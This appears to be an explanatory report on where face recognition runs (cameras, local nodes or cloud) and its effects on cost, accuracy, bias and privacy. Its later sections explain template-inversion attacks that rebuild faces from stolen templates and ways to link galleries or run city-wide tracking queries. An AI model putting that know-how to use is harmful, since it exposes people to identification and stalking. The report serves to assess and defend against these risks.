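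These timings also leave out the work of finding, cropping and aligning each face, which other software does first. Baobaid and Meribout (2025) explain in *Leveraging Simultaneous Usage of Edge GPU Hardware Engines for Video Face Detection* that detection time depends on the size of the frame, while recognition time grows with the number of faces. FaceLiVTv2-L needs 5.45 milliseconds per face on the Jetson's graphics processor. Processing nine faces one after another would take about 49 milliseconds, but a camera running at 30 frames a second delivers a new frame every 33 milliseconds. The camera can keep up by tracking each person and computing their template from one good frame.

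A single very cheap device may not be able to both detect and recognize faces. In *TriCloudEdge*, Violettas and Mamatas (2026) built a door system from two boards that cost roughly €10 each. The first board has at most 1 MB of working memory and only detects faces. It sends each face to the second board, which compares it with the enrolled people (four in their example).

The system also gives residents more privacy than visitors. When the second board fails to recognise a face, it uploads the picture to Amazon's cloud for a further search, so a courier's face goes to a data centre while the residents' faces stay in the building. Anyone buying a camera that "recognises faces locally" should ask what it does with pictures of strangers.

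Published power measurements mostly cover other kinds of image recognition, but they give a rough idea of how much power face recognition might need. In *Aerial Person Detection under Edge Constraints* (2026), a Raspberry Pi 5, a hobbyist computer, drew 2.28 watts when idle and another 0.43 watts when checking two frames a second for people. In *Towards Practical Precision Agriculture* (2026), a Jetson Orin Nano Super drew about 6.1 watts when idle and used about 0.08 joules to check each picture for fruit, which adds 0.8 watts at ten pictures a second. In both cases, idle power makes up most of the total.

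A few extra watts hardly matter for a street camera on mains power. A hundred of the Raspberry Pi boards would use about 2,400 kilowatt-hours a year, and a hundred of the Jetsons about 6,100. A battery doorbell has far less energy to spare. If its battery holds 20 watt-hours, the Raspberry Pi would drain it in under nine hours even when idle. If the board woke only for visitors, thirty times a day for ten seconds each, it would use about 0.23 watt-hours a day. The battery could then run recognition for nearly three months, not counting the camera, the radio and the energy needed to wake up. Limited power is therefore a reason to keep the doorbell asleep between visits, but it doesn't force a supplier to use the cloud.

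### Poor pictures limit every placement

Faces in street video are often small and blurred, and all models do much worse on them. *Low-Resolution Face Recognition* (2018) introduced TinyFace, a test set whose pictures average 20 by 16 pixels, according to Kim and colleagues. The model searches more than 150,000 gallery pictures for each face, and its score is how often the top match is the right person.

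Luevano, Öztürk and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Low-Resolution Face Recognition under Limited Data*, found that the compact EdgeFace-S was 59.66% accurate. Training it on artificially shrunken photographs raised this to 61.40%. A larger version of the network reached 71.08%, but it was also trained on more photographs. Scores from different papers can differ by tens of percentage points because researchers align the faces differently, so FaceLiVTv2-L's 49.5% in its own paper does not prove that it is worse than EdgeFace-S.

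Large models also make many errors on real surveillance video. *FaceMoE* (2026) presents a network that needs about 85 times as many operations as FaceLiVTv2-L. When both the search picture and the gallery came from surveillance cameras, it ranked the right person first in 44.81% of searches. With the threshold set so that 1% of searches for people outside the gallery returned a match, it found only 14.85% of the people in the gallery. Police usually have a clear photograph of the person they want, which makes the task easier. But the results show that running a larger model in a data centre cannot make up for detail missing from the video.

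Software that sharpens faces may make recognition worse. Luevano and colleagues trained a network to enlarge small faces. The pictures it produced were convincing, but using them lowered EdgeFace-S's score from 59.66% to 44.02%. They also found that the training method that worked best on artificially shrunken photographs did worst on faces that were small in the original image. A supplier's test on shrunken passport photographs is therefore weak evidence of how a street camera will perform.

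Moving the camera closer may improve recognition more than moving the processing to a data centre. When Luevano and colleagues shrank test faces to 14 pixels across, the compact models missed more than 90% of same-person pairs. At a front door, a visitor's face fills much more of the picture, and recognition can wait until they look up.

Compact models can also have different error rates for different racial groups. On clear pictures, EdgeFace-S had a false match rate of 0.74% for African faces and 0.07% for Caucasian faces, at a threshold the researchers had set on another test. Training on small faces did not consistently narrow the gap. The researchers did not test a large model in the same way, so the result does not show that shrinking a network causes the gap. Either way, a landlord needs error rates by group for the exact model in the camera.

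### One measured comparison

In *Optimizing Face Recognition Inference with a Collaborative Edge–Cloud Network*, Oroceo, Kim and colleagues (2022) ran face detection and recognition on 15 short videos in several arrangements. The device was a Jetson Nano, a small and now dated computer, and the "cloud" was a desktop PC with an Intel i5 processor.

| Arrangement | Frames per second |
|---|---|
| Everything on the Jetson Nano | 3.9 to 7.7 |
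| Everything on the PC, first set-up | 10.2 to 21.5 |
| Everything on the PC, receiving streamed video | 5.0 to 34.3 |
| Detection on the Nano, recognition on the PC | 33.0 to 65.5 |

The paper's main result is that the split arrangement ran 8.5 times as fast as the Nano and 1.91 times as fast as the PC. Those ratios compare each arrangement's best result, even when the results came from different videos. On individual videos, the split was 7 to 10 times as fast as the Nano alone and 1.3 to 7.5 times as fast as the PC with streamed video.

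The experiment is good evidence that recognition was too demanding for that small computer, and that sending a cropped face is more efficient than sending a whole video. It is weaker evidence about a real data centre, because the PC did not have to serve thousands of other cameras. Even the slowest result, four frames a second, may be good enough for a home, since a visitor would wait roughly a quarter of a second for each attempt. The split arrangement is faster, but it sends a picture of every face to another machine, including the faces of people who never enrolled.

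Compact networks reduce the advantage of a powerful remote computer. *Adaptive AI Task Partitioning and Safe Offloading in Heterogeneous Edge-Cloud Continuum* (2026) reports timings for general image recognition. VGG16, an old and heavy network, ran about 570 times as fast on the cloud machine as on the edge device. MobileNetV2, designed for phones, ran about 17 times as fast on the cloud machine, taking 4.18 milliseconds instead of 71.9. Neither comparison includes the time needed to send the picture.

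On a slow connection, sending the picture can take longer than recognising the face. *On the Impact of Black-box Deployment Strategies for Edge AI on Latency* (2024) tested four general vision models over a 200-megabit link to a nearby machine and a 1-megabit link to the cloud, and found that input size and bandwidth strongly affected the delay. At 1 megabit per second, a compressed full frame of 300 kilobytes takes 2.4 seconds to upload, an uncompressed face crop of 112 by 112 pixels takes 0.3 seconds, and a template takes 0.016 seconds.

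*A Design and Application of Municipal Service Platform Based on Cloud-Edge Collaboration* reports a test that included face recognition in a Chinese city's public service hall. Local processing cut the delay by two-thirds, but made no obvious difference on the first run, because the local machine still had to fetch what it needed from the cloud. The shorter delay therefore matters more at a door used by the same residents every day than in a service where the same person rarely appears twice. A door camera that stores its own gallery also keeps working when the internet connection fails.

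### What a hundred cameras send

Suppose a city has 100 cameras, each streaming video at 4 megabits per second all day. Baobaid and Meribout give just under that rate for modern compressed video. A day has 86,400 seconds and a byte has 8 bits, so the total is

100 × 4 megabits × 86,400 / 8 = 4.3 terabytes a day

Now suppose that each camera computes templates itself and sees 10,000 faces a day. If it sends one template of 512 numbers per face, at 4 bytes a number, the total is

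100 × 10,000 × 512 × 4 bytes = 2 gigabytes a day

| What the cameras send | Total for 100 cameras per day |
|---|---|
| All video | 4.3 terabytes |
| One uncompressed face crop per face | 38 gigabytes |
| One template per face | 2 gigabytes |
| Alerts only | A few megabytes at most, if alerts are rare and carry small pictures |

The template figure leaves out times, camera numbers and encryption overhead. It also assumes that the camera follows each person and sends only one template. If it sent 50 per person, the total would be about 100 gigabytes, still only a fortieth of the video. The video figure would be lower if the cameras streamed only when they detected movement.

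On-camera recognition saves bandwidth only if the cameras store or delete their footage and upload just the clips that somebody needs. If the city also wants all the video in a central archive, the cameras will still have to upload the 4.3 terabytes.

Cost comparisons depend heavily on the prices assumed. Suppose, using invented prices, that a cloud service charges €1 per 1,000 faces and that a camera with built-in recognition costs €200 more than a plain one. Processing the city's million faces a day in the cloud would cost €1,000 a day, so the avoided fees would cover the extra €20,000 for 100 cameras in 20 days. If the city negotiated a price of €0.02 per 1,000 faces, this would take 1,000 days. One extra €150 maintenance visit per camera each year would then add €15,000, more than the annual cloud bill of €7,300.

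A supplier's estimate is also an illustration, and the buyer should redo it with local figures for faces, visits and electricity. Quoted prices can also leave out necessary costs. The €10 price of each board in Violettas and Mamatas's system doesn't include a weatherproof case, a power supply or installation.

### Why a household is the easier case

Storage is rarely what prevents a camera from holding its own gallery. At 2 kilobytes per template, galleries take up the following space:

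| Gallery | Templates | Space |
|---|---|---|
| Ring's limit for one home | 50 | 0.1 MB |
| Ana's apartment block | 300 | 0.6 MB |
| Medium-sized watchlist | 10,000 | 20 MB |
| Very large watchlist | 1,000,000 | 2 GB |

Searching the gallery is also quick unless the gallery is very large. Comparing one face with 10,000 stored templates takes about 5 million multiplications, less than 2% of the arithmetic FaceLiVTv2-L needs to compute that face's template. With a million stored templates, the search takes more arithmetic than computing the template, and the camera has to read 2 gigabytes of memory for every face unless it uses an index or stores the templates at lower precision.

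A household passes nearly all the tests. Its gallery is tiny and changes only when the family adds a new friend, visitors come close to the lens, and few people arrive at once. A looser threshold is acceptable because the camera compares each face with only a few dozen templates, and a mistake usually means a wrong name on a phone. If the doorbell gets a new recognition model, it can recompute the family's templates from saved photographs in seconds. Ring's decision to recognise faces in the cloud therefore looks like a design and business choice rather than a technical necessity, at least for its wired cameras. Google's newer Nest cameras store face data in their own memory, which supports this view.

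A good on-camera model can also easily handle the entrance to a block of flats with 300 residents, especially if residents tap a fob first, because the camera then has to compare each face with only one stored face.

A large watchlist is harder because it keeps changing. The amount of data is small. If police add or replace 200 templates a day, each camera needs only 0.4 megabytes of updates. The difficulty is getting every change to every camera. If each of 100 cameras has an independent 2% chance of being offline at a given moment, the chance that all of them receive an update immediately is

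0.98^100 = 13%

A camera that misses an update to its watchlist may fail to spot a missing child police have just added. It may also keep raising alerts for someone they have removed, and officers could stop that person for no reason. Operators can limit the harm by giving each list an expiry time. A camera that has not received a new copy by then deletes the old one and stops searching.

Replacing the recognition model is riskier still, because templates from different models cannot be compared without conversion. The operator has to recompute the whole watchlist from the original photographs and switch each camera to the new model and watchlist at the same time.

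### The privacy cost of copying a watchlist

Matching on the camera most benefits passers-by who are not on the watchlist, because nothing about them has to travel over the network. In the city above, this keeps a million templates a day on the cameras. The benefit is lost if the cameras also stream their video elsewhere.

People on the watchlist lose by the same arrangement. A central system needs one working copy of a 10,000-person list, but 100 cameras need 100 copies, which puts a million templates on lampposts and walls. A thief needs only one camera to get the whole list. If each camera had an independent 1% chance a year of someone stealing it or breaking into it, the chance of losing at least one copy in a year would be

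1 − 0.99^100 = 63%

The 1% is an assumption, and real break-ins are not independent, because a single software flaw could expose every camera at once. Attackers can also breach a central server, but its operator can keep it in a locked room and watch for intruders, which is hard to do for a hundred street cameras.

Leaving names off the cameras is sensible but gives only partial protection. A stolen camera contains both the recognition model and the templates it made, so a thief who can run the model could give it a photograph of a neighbour or former partner and find out whether that person is on the list. The list may include missing children and trafficking victims as well as suspects.

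The operator therefore has to weigh a small risk to a great many passers-by against a more serious risk to the people on the list. A short list for one operation favours matching on the camera, particularly if officers load it just beforehand and delete it afterwards, as the Metropolitan Police did in Croydon. The risk to listed people is greater when unattended cameras permanently hold a list of thousands, which favours matching elsewhere. Central matching keeps the list in one place, but every passer-by's template has to travel there. Matching on a shared node nearby would need fewer copies of the list than matching on each camera. In any of these designs, the operator can reduce the risk by giving each location only the part of the list it needs.

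## Use a fog node or home hub as a middle tier

If a city's 100 cameras share ten nearby nodes, the watchlist has to be stored in ten places instead of 100. With the same assumed 1% annual chance of a theft or break-in at each machine, the chance of losing at least one copy in a year falls from 63% to 1 − 0.99^10, or about 10%. If each machine has a 2% chance of being offline, an update reaches all ten nodes at once 82% of the time, against 13% for 100 cameras. The drawback is that data about passers-by leaves the camera, and whoever runs a node can see what its ten cameras capture.

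### When a middle tier helps

A shared node can do the recognition when the cameras lack the computing power, but the process isn't always quick. In the two-board door system that Violettas and Mamatas built, the cheaper board took about 4.5 seconds to find a face, and the second board took about 1.1 seconds to compare it with the enrolled people. Sending the picture from one board to the other took 8 to 11 seconds on average, longer than either step. Adding Amazon's cloud lengthened the round trip by about a quarter.

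The cloud step, which handles the faces the second board doesn't recognise, also made serious mistakes. The researchers sent 158 AI-generated faces to Amazon's celebrity recognition service, which misidentified 99 of them as famous people.

A node also helps when several cameras need the same gallery. If Ana's block has cameras at the street door, the garage and the bicycle store, the landlord can enrol her once and remove her once when she moves out. Apple's home hub does the same for the cameras in one house.

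Finally, a node can keep video inside a building or district. London's police used to work this way. The Surveillance Camera Commissioner's *Self Assessment Tool* (2018), which the force completed in February 2020, describes up to six cameras sharing one control centre in a van, with no connection to outside systems. The Croydon pilot did not use a van. The IET's *Facial recognition pilot in south London leads to 100 arrests* reports that officers could monitor the feeds remotely, and Computer Weekly reports the same arrangement for the new West End cameras. Pictures from these cameras therefore leave the street, and passers-by can no longer see where they are received.

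### A police search run on fog nodes

Grambow, Hasenburg and Bermbach (2018), in *Public Video Surveillance*, proposed a way for police to look for a particular person without collecting a whole city's video in one place. A search has five steps:

1. A police officer submits photographs of the wanted person and chooses the area, and therefore the nodes, to search.
2. A second person with supervisor rights approves the request. The authors have a court in mind, but would also accept a senior officer from another department.
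3. A central cloud service trains a recognition model on the photographs and sends it to the chosen nodes.
4. Each node compares the faces in its camera's live video with the models it has received.
5. When a face matches, the node cuts out the part of the video that shows the person and sends it to the cloud service, where authorised users can watch it and decide what to do.

If nothing matches, the node sends nothing, so someone who crosses the square without a match does not appear in any central store. The clip of a wanted person may still show other people, and a false match sends the police a clip of somebody innocent.

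The design also requires two people to approve changes to accounts and nodes, and any access to search results. A log records every action. Each entry contains a hash, a short code computed from the entry before it, so if someone alters an old entry, it no longer matches the hash in the next one. According to the paper, these safeguards cannot stop an officer and a supervisor who conspire, but they give others a chance to find out.

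The researchers built a small prototype with two Raspberry Pi computers and Amazon's cloud. Each Raspberry Pi had its own camera, so the prototype was closer to device placement than to a node shared by a neighbourhood. They describe its recognition as reliable in the laboratory but give no error rates, timings or number of people tested. One of their three Raspberry Pis overheated and failed permanently. The software needed many good photographs of the wanted person for training. A current network can compute a template from a single photograph, so a modern version could send each node a two-kilobyte template and skip the training.

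A proposed buffer, which was not built, would keep 24 to 72 hours of video on each node so that police could search the recent past. Officers would have to collect the video on site, for example on a portable drive. It would include everyone who passed the node, whether or not they matched.

A more serious weakness is that only the central service checks the court's approval before it sends out a model. The nodes then search for anyone whose model they receive, so an intruder or official who controlled the service could run a search without going to the court. The nodes would be harder to misuse if they checked the court's digital signature themselves.

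### Blur faces before the video moves on

An operator who wants to watch a crowd without identifying anyone can have the node blur every face and pass on only the altered video. The blurring has to happen before any face recognition. According to a Metropolitan Police leaflet, the force's system pixelates people who are not on the watchlist, but it must already have scanned their faces to check them against the list, so the pixelation hides them only from the officer looking at the screen.

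Yuan, Nikouei and colleagues (2020), in *Minor Privacy Protection Through Real-time Video Processing at the Edge*, aimed to blur children's faces but not adults'. Their software computes a template for each face and compares it with those of 100 children and 100 adults. Running on a desktop-class computer, it classified 1,842 of 2,000 test pictures correctly, or 92.1%. Yuan and colleagues also mention a setting that catches only 70% of children and wrongly blurs 20% of adults. Any child the software mistakes for an adult appears unblurred in the video, and the software has to compute a template of every child's face. Blurring everyone avoids both problems and needs only face detection.

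*BLINDSPOT* (2025) lets bystanders signal that they do not want to appear, and its software then blurs their faces. According to the paper, the software could use stronger, irreversible methods such as full redaction.

Even a well-blurred face leaves the rest of the person visible. Cavicchioli, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *CityOS*, call blurring fragile because gait, body shape, clothing, and the times and places of sightings can identify someone, especially if the operator keeps the video or links several locations. Some newer designs therefore send no ordinary picture of the person:

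| Design | What leaves the camera or local node | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| *On-Device Generative AI for GDPR-Compliant Visual Monitoring* (2026) | Written alerts about what the camera detected | Whether the wording could identify someone |
| *Privacy-Aware Camera 2.0 Technical Report* (2026) | A skeleton figure in place of each person | How long each figure keeps its identifying number |
| *A Real-Time Privacy-Preserving Behavior Recognition System via Edge-Cloud Collaboration* (2026) | Lists of numbers used to detect falls or smoking | Evidence that nobody can turn the numbers back into a picture |

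Cavicchioli and colleagues' own system, CityOS, lets an application process live video for a few seconds or minutes inside a sealed program, which the node then erases. Applications can send warnings to nearby devices, but they can send a central server only statistics with random noise added. This is enough to count cyclists or warn drivers about pedestrians, but not to open Ana's door.

*Intelligent Frame Selection as a Privacy-Friendlier Alternative to Face Recognition* (2021) takes almost the opposite approach. The camera stores one clear picture of each passer-by and hides it until police obtain legal authorisation. It doesn't identify anyone at the time, but the hidden pictures would serve well as a gallery for a later search.

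### Recognition without a central gallery

A door can recognise residents without the landlord keeping a gallery. Digidow, a research project at Johannes Kepler University Linz, gives each person a software agent that stores their template on a home server, a phone or a cloud service they choose. *An Architecture for Distributed Digital Identities in the Physical World* (Mayrhofer, Roland and colleagues, 2025) explains how it works.

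Before Ana gets home, her agent checks that the door's sensor runs approved software. It then sends the sensor her template for temporary use, along with a signed credential showing that the template is hers. When the sensor recognises her, it notifies the agent, which sends the door proof that she lives there. The proof needs to show only that a resident has arrived, not which one.

The researchers tested this with the sensor on a Raspberry Pi 5 and everything else on a laptop. A transaction averaged 0.38 seconds over a direct connection and 3.5 seconds over Tor, a network that hides who is communicating with whom. Without such protection, someone monitoring internet traffic could see which doors contact Ana's agent and reconstruct her day. The researchers estimate from the timings of the separate steps that a picture containing ten faces would take 2.5 seconds and one containing 100 would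 take 24 seconds, so the system would suit a front door but not a station concourse.

Because an agent sends its owner's template to many sensors, it helps to have one small template that works well everywhere. Hofer, Roland and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient aggregation of face embeddings for decentralized face recognition deployments (extended version)*, tested whether averaging the templates from several photographs would provide one. For n photographs with templates e₁ to eₙ, the combined template is

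t = (e₁ + e₂ + … + eₙ) / n

The test used 30 pictures each of 2,323 celebrities, with ten to make a template and the other 20 to test it. The average distance between a template and other pictures of the same person was 0.748 when the template came from a single picture and 0.410 when it came from ten, 1.8 times smaller. The distance to other people's pictures also fell, from 1.958 to 1.622, because averaging makes the template vector shorter. The figures fit squared distances, with single-picture templates of length 1. If so, the average cosine similarity between pictures of the same person rose from about 0.63 to 0.77, while that between different people stayed close to zero. This improvement is smaller than the factor of 1.8 suggests.

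A few different views were nearly as good as hundreds of similar ones. The researchers also photographed people turning their heads in a single session. One photograph gave a distance of 0.699, two to nine spread across the session gave 0.325, and the full set of 117 to 463 gave 0.291. In 82% of cases, the best three photographs of a person were one from the front and one from each side. An operator can therefore enrol someone well in a few seconds. However, the researchers measured distances, not error rates, so their results do not show how many fewer residents a door would wrongly refuse. They also argue that an averaged template would be harder to turn back into any one original photograph, but they did not test this.

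Even if each person's template is stored with its owner, someone else still controls the sensor. Mayrhofer and colleagues describe a "power imbalance" between the sensor's operator and the people it scans, including those who are only standing in view and have no agent. To address this, they propose a security chip that proves which software the sensor started with, but it would not reveal an attacker who took over the software later.

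### Who controls the node

The person who administers a node can usually enrol people and can read and search match records. That person is often not the one whose face the cameras scan.

| Node | Usual administrator | Who writes its software | Where a scanned person can complain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hub in a home | The account owner | The hub's maker | The householder |
| Server in a block of flats | The landlord, managing agent or a contractor | The lock or camera supplier | The landlord or a regulator |
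| Node for a city district | The police or council | The recognition supplier | The operator, a regulator or a court |

A nearby server can be worse for a tenant than a distant one if the landlord controls the data. Tenants at Atlantic Plaza Towers in Brooklyn successfully opposed a face recognition door. CityLab (2019) reported that the supplier, StoneLock, said it had no access to the captured data and did not share it with anyone. The landlord would have controlled the data, so this arrangement would have protected the tenants from a company with little interest in them, but not from the landlord they were in dispute with.

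The management was already using its ordinary cameras against the tenants. *Brooklyn Tenants File Legal Opposition to Landlord’s Application*, published by the tenants' lawyers at Legal Services NYC, says that the building manager regularly slipped photographs under tenants' doors and accused them of breaking building rules. Tenants told amNewYork that they had received notices about what the cameras had recorded them carrying home, and that a guard had called the police on people handing out flyers in the lobby.

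If named match records had been kept on a server in the basement, the manager could have searched for an organiser's name and seen every evening she came home and who came in with her. A supplier's employee in another state could perhaps have run the same search, but would have had no reason to and could not have threatened her tenancy. However, keeping the records in the cloud would be less intrusive only if the landlord could not search them through an app. A landlord who wants only a working door can have the server open it without storing names, or pay an outside firm to run the server under a contract that forbids searches on the landlord's behalf.

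### One query sent to every node

Grambow and colleagues argue that scattered nodes make it harder to compile movement profiles, because no central store holds all the video. This protects against a thief who breaks into one node or an official who wants to browse a central archive, but not against an authority that can send the same query to every node.

In a city with 1,000 nodes, sending one person's template to all of them takes about two megabytes in total. Each node reports when it detects the person, and the authority sorts the reports by time. The result is a cross-camera search, even though no node has shared its other video. The 2018 proposal lets police choose the search area but sets no upper limit on its size. If the nodes could also search a 72-hour buffer remotely, the first report would already cover three days. The authority could also send a million templates, at two gigabytes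 per node, and use the nodes to identify much of the city's population as people walked past.

The EU has adopted a similar arrangement for police databases. According to a text published by the European Parliament, the 2024 Prüm II regulation provides for a router that sends one biometric query simultaneously to Europol's data and to all or selected member states' databases. eucrim's *Prüm II Regulation Enters Into Force* notes that facial images are one of the new categories of data. The system covers police records, not street cameras, but it shows that separate databases can be searched as if they were one.

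*Bugs in our Pockets* (2021) makes a related objection to software that would check people's phones for illegal material. It argues that because such software runs on everyone's device, not just suspects' devices, governments could easily force its use for much broader purposes. The same objection applies to search software installed on every street node.

Digidow's signed credentials are a partial defence against a stalker who wants to register a former partner's face at every door, because the stalker cannot get a credential for that face. But the design depends on the bodies that issue credentials not creating a second one for somebody's face. A government that issued them could create one for a journalist's face and register that face with every sensor.

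A city could limit how many nodes each request covers. With a limit of 20, for example, police would need 50 approvals to search all 1,000 nodes. This helps only if whoever approves the requests notices that they concern the same person. *Judge, Jury & Encryptioner* (2019), which deals with police access to locked devices, recommends making each access require enough resources that nobody can scale it up to mass surveillance. Requiring officers to visit a node to search its stored video would have this effect, because visiting 1,000 nodes at half an hour each would take 500 hours. The same rule would delay a search for a missing child, so a city might allow remote searches of live video in a small area and require visits only for stored video.

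Logs are cheaper and do not slow an urgent search. Prüm II requires authorities to log every search, according to EUR-Lex's *Police cooperation automated search and exchange of data*. But a log can expose misuse only after it happens, and only if someone outside the force reads it. An operator with all the signing keys could rewrite the whole chain of entries, so an independent body should hold its own copy. The entries name suspects and missing people, so the public should see only totals, including the number of nodes each search covered.

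Split authorisation can stop a search before it starts. Each node would refuse any query without valid signatures from both the police and a court, and different organisations would run the nodes. Cavicchioli and colleagues recommend independent administration where possible, so that an attacker who takes over one location does not gain control of the others. A police force acting alone would then have to deceive or break into several organisations to run a search.

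A government that can give orders to the court, the police and every node operator could still run the search. Cavicchioli and colleagues exclude such a government from their threat model. The remaining technical protection is to keep less data. If the nodes delete the video and templates of people who do not match, the government cannot use an order issued on Friday to find out where someone was on Wednesday, but it can still make every node look for them from Friday on.

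## Protect face templates that leave the device

Even if a system deletes the templates of people who don't match, it has to keep a gallery to compare them with. Unless every camera holds a copy of that gallery, new templates have to be sent to the device or server that stores it. Software can turn Ana's template back into a face that looks like hers, and can use it to find her in somebody else's database. Suppliers often present sending templates as private because the camera sends a list of numbers and no picture. This is partly true, since a template leaves out the background and nobody could recognise Ana by reading 512 numbers.

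### From a template back to a face

An attacker can train a neural network to reconstruct a face from a stolen template. The attacker first runs photographs of strangers through the recognition software and records the template it produces for each one. The attacker then trains the network to generate a face from each template. The face should resemble the original photograph, and the recognition software should give it nearly the same template. The network can't recover details that the template never held, such as the background, so it fills them in with plausible ones.

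The attacker must be able to use the recognition software but doesn't need to see how it works inside. Researchers call this black-box access, and buying the supplier's development kit may be enough to get it.

In an early study, *On the Reconstruction of Face Images from Deep Face Templates*, Mai, Cao and colleagues (2017) reconstructed faces from the templates of FaceNet, a 2015 recognition network. They had black-box access to the network and knew nothing about the people whose templates they attacked. They tested the reconstructions on the LFW photographs, with a threshold that accepted 0.1% of different-person pairs. Of the reconstructed faces, 95.2% matched the photograph the template was made from, and 58.1% matched a different photograph of the same person. A match with the original photograph is enough to get into the system the template leaked from, while a match with other photographs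 lets an attacker look for the person elsewhere.

Reconstruction has since improved. In *LBFTI*, Shen, Gan and Xia (2026) trained a network on 70,000 public photographs to draw the eyebrows, eyes, nose and mouth separately before assembling the whole face. They attacked templates from ArcFace, again with black-box access. On LFW, at the same false match rate, 99.9% of the reconstructed faces matched the original photograph and 95.1% matched a different photograph of the same person. The change of recognition model may account for part of the improvement. On AgeDB, which has pictures of the same people at very different ages, only 33% matched a different photograph, though genuine photographs are also harder to match across decades.

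A 2024 method scored even higher, at 98.4%, on different LFW photographs in a later comparison by some of the same researchers. *Realistic Face Reconstruction from Facial Embeddings via Diffusion Models* (Han, Li and Denzler, 2026) describes that method's pictures as blurrier and presents a new method that takes 2.6 seconds per face. Han, Li and Denzler also attacked four research systems that disguise the picture before computing a template from it. Faces reconstructed from three of these systems' templates succeeded about as often as those from ordinary systems. A buyer should ask whether a "privacy-preserving" product protects the template as well as the picture.

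Keeping the recognition model secret protects templates less than it used to. Earlier reconstruction networks did no better than chance on templates from a model they hadn't trained on. At a threshold that accepts 1% of different-person pairs, about 1% of their faces matched. Shen, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *GMoE-FTI*, trained one network on templates from five models and tested it on templates from other models. Between 35% and 47% of its faces matched the original photograph, and about 20% matched a different photograph of the same person.

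### Linking two databases

An attacker doesn't need to reconstruct a face to learn something from a template. Suppose Ana's landlord and a clinic across town use the same recognition model. The landlord's gallery has 300 names and templates. The clinic, to be careful, stores 10,000 patients' templates under code numbers. Someone who obtains both galleries can compare every template in one with every template in the other:

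300 × 10,000 = 3 million comparisons

At a false match rate of one in a million, this produces about three wrong pairs. Most of the other pairs above the threshold belong to residents who really are patients, and their names are in the landlord's gallery. *General Framework to Evaluate Unlinkability in Biometric Template Protection Systems* (2023) defines linkage as deciding whether two templates from different systems belong to the same person. Linkage is harder when the systems use different models, but a simple conversion between models can remove much of that difficulty.

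### What template protection should achieve

The international standard on biometric protection, ISO/IEC 24745, sets three aims:

- **Irreversibility:** nobody can feasibly recover the original template or face from the protected version.
- **Unlinkability:** nobody can tell whether protected templates in two databases belong to the same person.
- **Renewability:** if a protected template leaks, the operator can cancel it and issue a different one for the same face.

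Renewability matters because Ana can change a stolen password but not her face. Renewability depends on irreversibility, since a new template is little use if the thief can reconstruct her face from the old one.

Ordinary encryption can't protect a gallery while the system is using it. Two photographs of Ana produce slightly different templates, which ordinary encryption turns into completely different results. As Mai and colleagues explain, the system therefore has to decrypt the templates before comparing them. Whoever controls the matching server can then read them. The table compares four ways to avoid this.

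| Protection | What the matching server can read | Who holds the secret | What people have to trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keyed transformation | Transformed templates and their scores | The user's fob or phone, or the operator | The transformation is hard to reverse |
| Homomorphic encryption | Only encrypted data, or in some designs the new template as well | The camera or a separate key server | The key holder and the matching server do not collude |
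| Secure multi-party computation | Random-looking shares | Nobody alone, because each server has one share | The servers' operators do not pool their shares |
| Trusted hardware | Nothing outside a sealed part of the chip | The sealed part of the chip | The chip's maker and the software inside |

### Keyed transformations

A keyed transformation scrambles each template with a secret specific to that person but still allows templates to be compared. Stragapede, Merrick and colleagues (2025), in *Securing Face and Fingerprint Templates in Humanitarian Biometric Systems*, chose one called PolyProtect for aid workers' phones. The team, which included staff of the International Committee of the Red Cross, had reason to worry about lost devices. After taking control of Afghanistan, the Taliban used biometric equipment left by the US Army to find out who had dealt with the Army.

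PolyProtect combines several numbers from the template into one. Suppose that three of Ana's numbers are 0.5, −0.2 and 0.1. Her secret consists of the multipliers 3, −7 and 10 and the powers 2, 1 and 3. The protected number is

3 × 0.5² + (−7) × (−0.2) + 10 × 0.1³ = 2.16

If this leaks, the operator can give her new multipliers, −4, 5 and 20, and new powers, 1, 3 and 2. The same face then produces

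−4 × 0.5 + 5 × (−0.2)³ + 20 × 0.1² = −1.84

Stragapede and colleagues combined the template's numbers seven at a time. If the groups don't overlap, an attacker who knows the secret still has only one equation for every seven unknowns. Overlapping groups keep more detail but give the attacker more equations.

PolyProtect needs little enough computation to run on a cheap phone. In tests on faces from an aid project in Ethiopia, verification was more accurate with PolyProtect than without it, presumably because the software transforms an impostor's template with the wrong secret. Identification takes more computation, because the software has to transform each new template once for every enrolled person.

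Stragapede and colleagues judged that PolyProtect would remain irreversible even if a thief took the device and every secret on it. Han and colleagues' results are less reassuring. They trained a network to reconstruct faces from protected templates, then checked the reconstructed faces with four recognition models, at a threshold that accepts 1% of pairs of different people as matches.

| Template | Average success | Range across the four models |
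|---|---|---|
| No added protection | 83% | 67% to 98% |
| MLP-Hash, with one key for everyone | 66% | 55% to 82% |
| SlerpFace | 28% | 8% to 79% |
| PolyProtect | 20% | 6% to 50% |

MLP-Hash is meant to be used with a different key for each person, so the test was unfair to it. PolyProtect did best, but half of the faces reconstructed from its templates still fooled one of the four models, a small network designed for phones. Keyed transformations reduce the damage from a leak, but operators shouldn't describe them as irreversible.

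### One encrypted comparison, from camera to door

Homomorphic encryption lets a server add and multiply encrypted numbers without decrypting them. For example, a server that holds encrypted versions of 3 and 5 can produce an encrypted 8 without learning any of the three numbers.

De Micheli, Hafiz and colleagues (2026), in *Lightweight, Practical Encrypted Face Recognition with GPU Support*, describe a system that encrypts both the gallery and the new template. Applied to Ana's street door, with the invented three-number templates from earlier, it would work like this:

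1. At enrolment, the landlord's computer scales Ana's template (2, 1, 2) to length 1, which gives (2/3, 1/3, 2/3). It encrypts these numbers and sends them to the server.
2. When she comes home, the door computes the template (6, 2, 3), scales it to (6/7, 2/7, 3/7), encrypts it and sends it too.
3. The server multiplies the encrypted numbers in pairs and adds the results. Inside the encryption, the total is 12/21 + 2/21 + 6/21 = 20/21, or about 0.95.
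4. The server tests this total against the threshold of 0.93. It can't simply look to see which is larger, so it calculates a formula made of additions and multiplications. The result is close to 1 for scores above the threshold and close to 0 for scores below it.
5. The server returns the encrypted result. The door, which has the only decryption key, reads it as 1 and opens.

The server can make many of these comparisons at once because one encrypted block holds 16,384 numbers. Approximating the threshold with a formula reduces accuracy very little. In 2.2 million comparisons, De Micheli and colleagues found one decision that differed from the result without encryption.

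The door is the weak point because it holds the decryption key. The gallery and the new template have to be encrypted under the same key, so the landlord encrypts the gallery under the door's key. Someone who broke into both the door and the server could decrypt every resident's template. With several doors, the landlord would have to give them all the same key or store a separate encrypted gallery for each. *BioZKFHE* (2026) divides the key among a committee so that no single member can decrypt a result.

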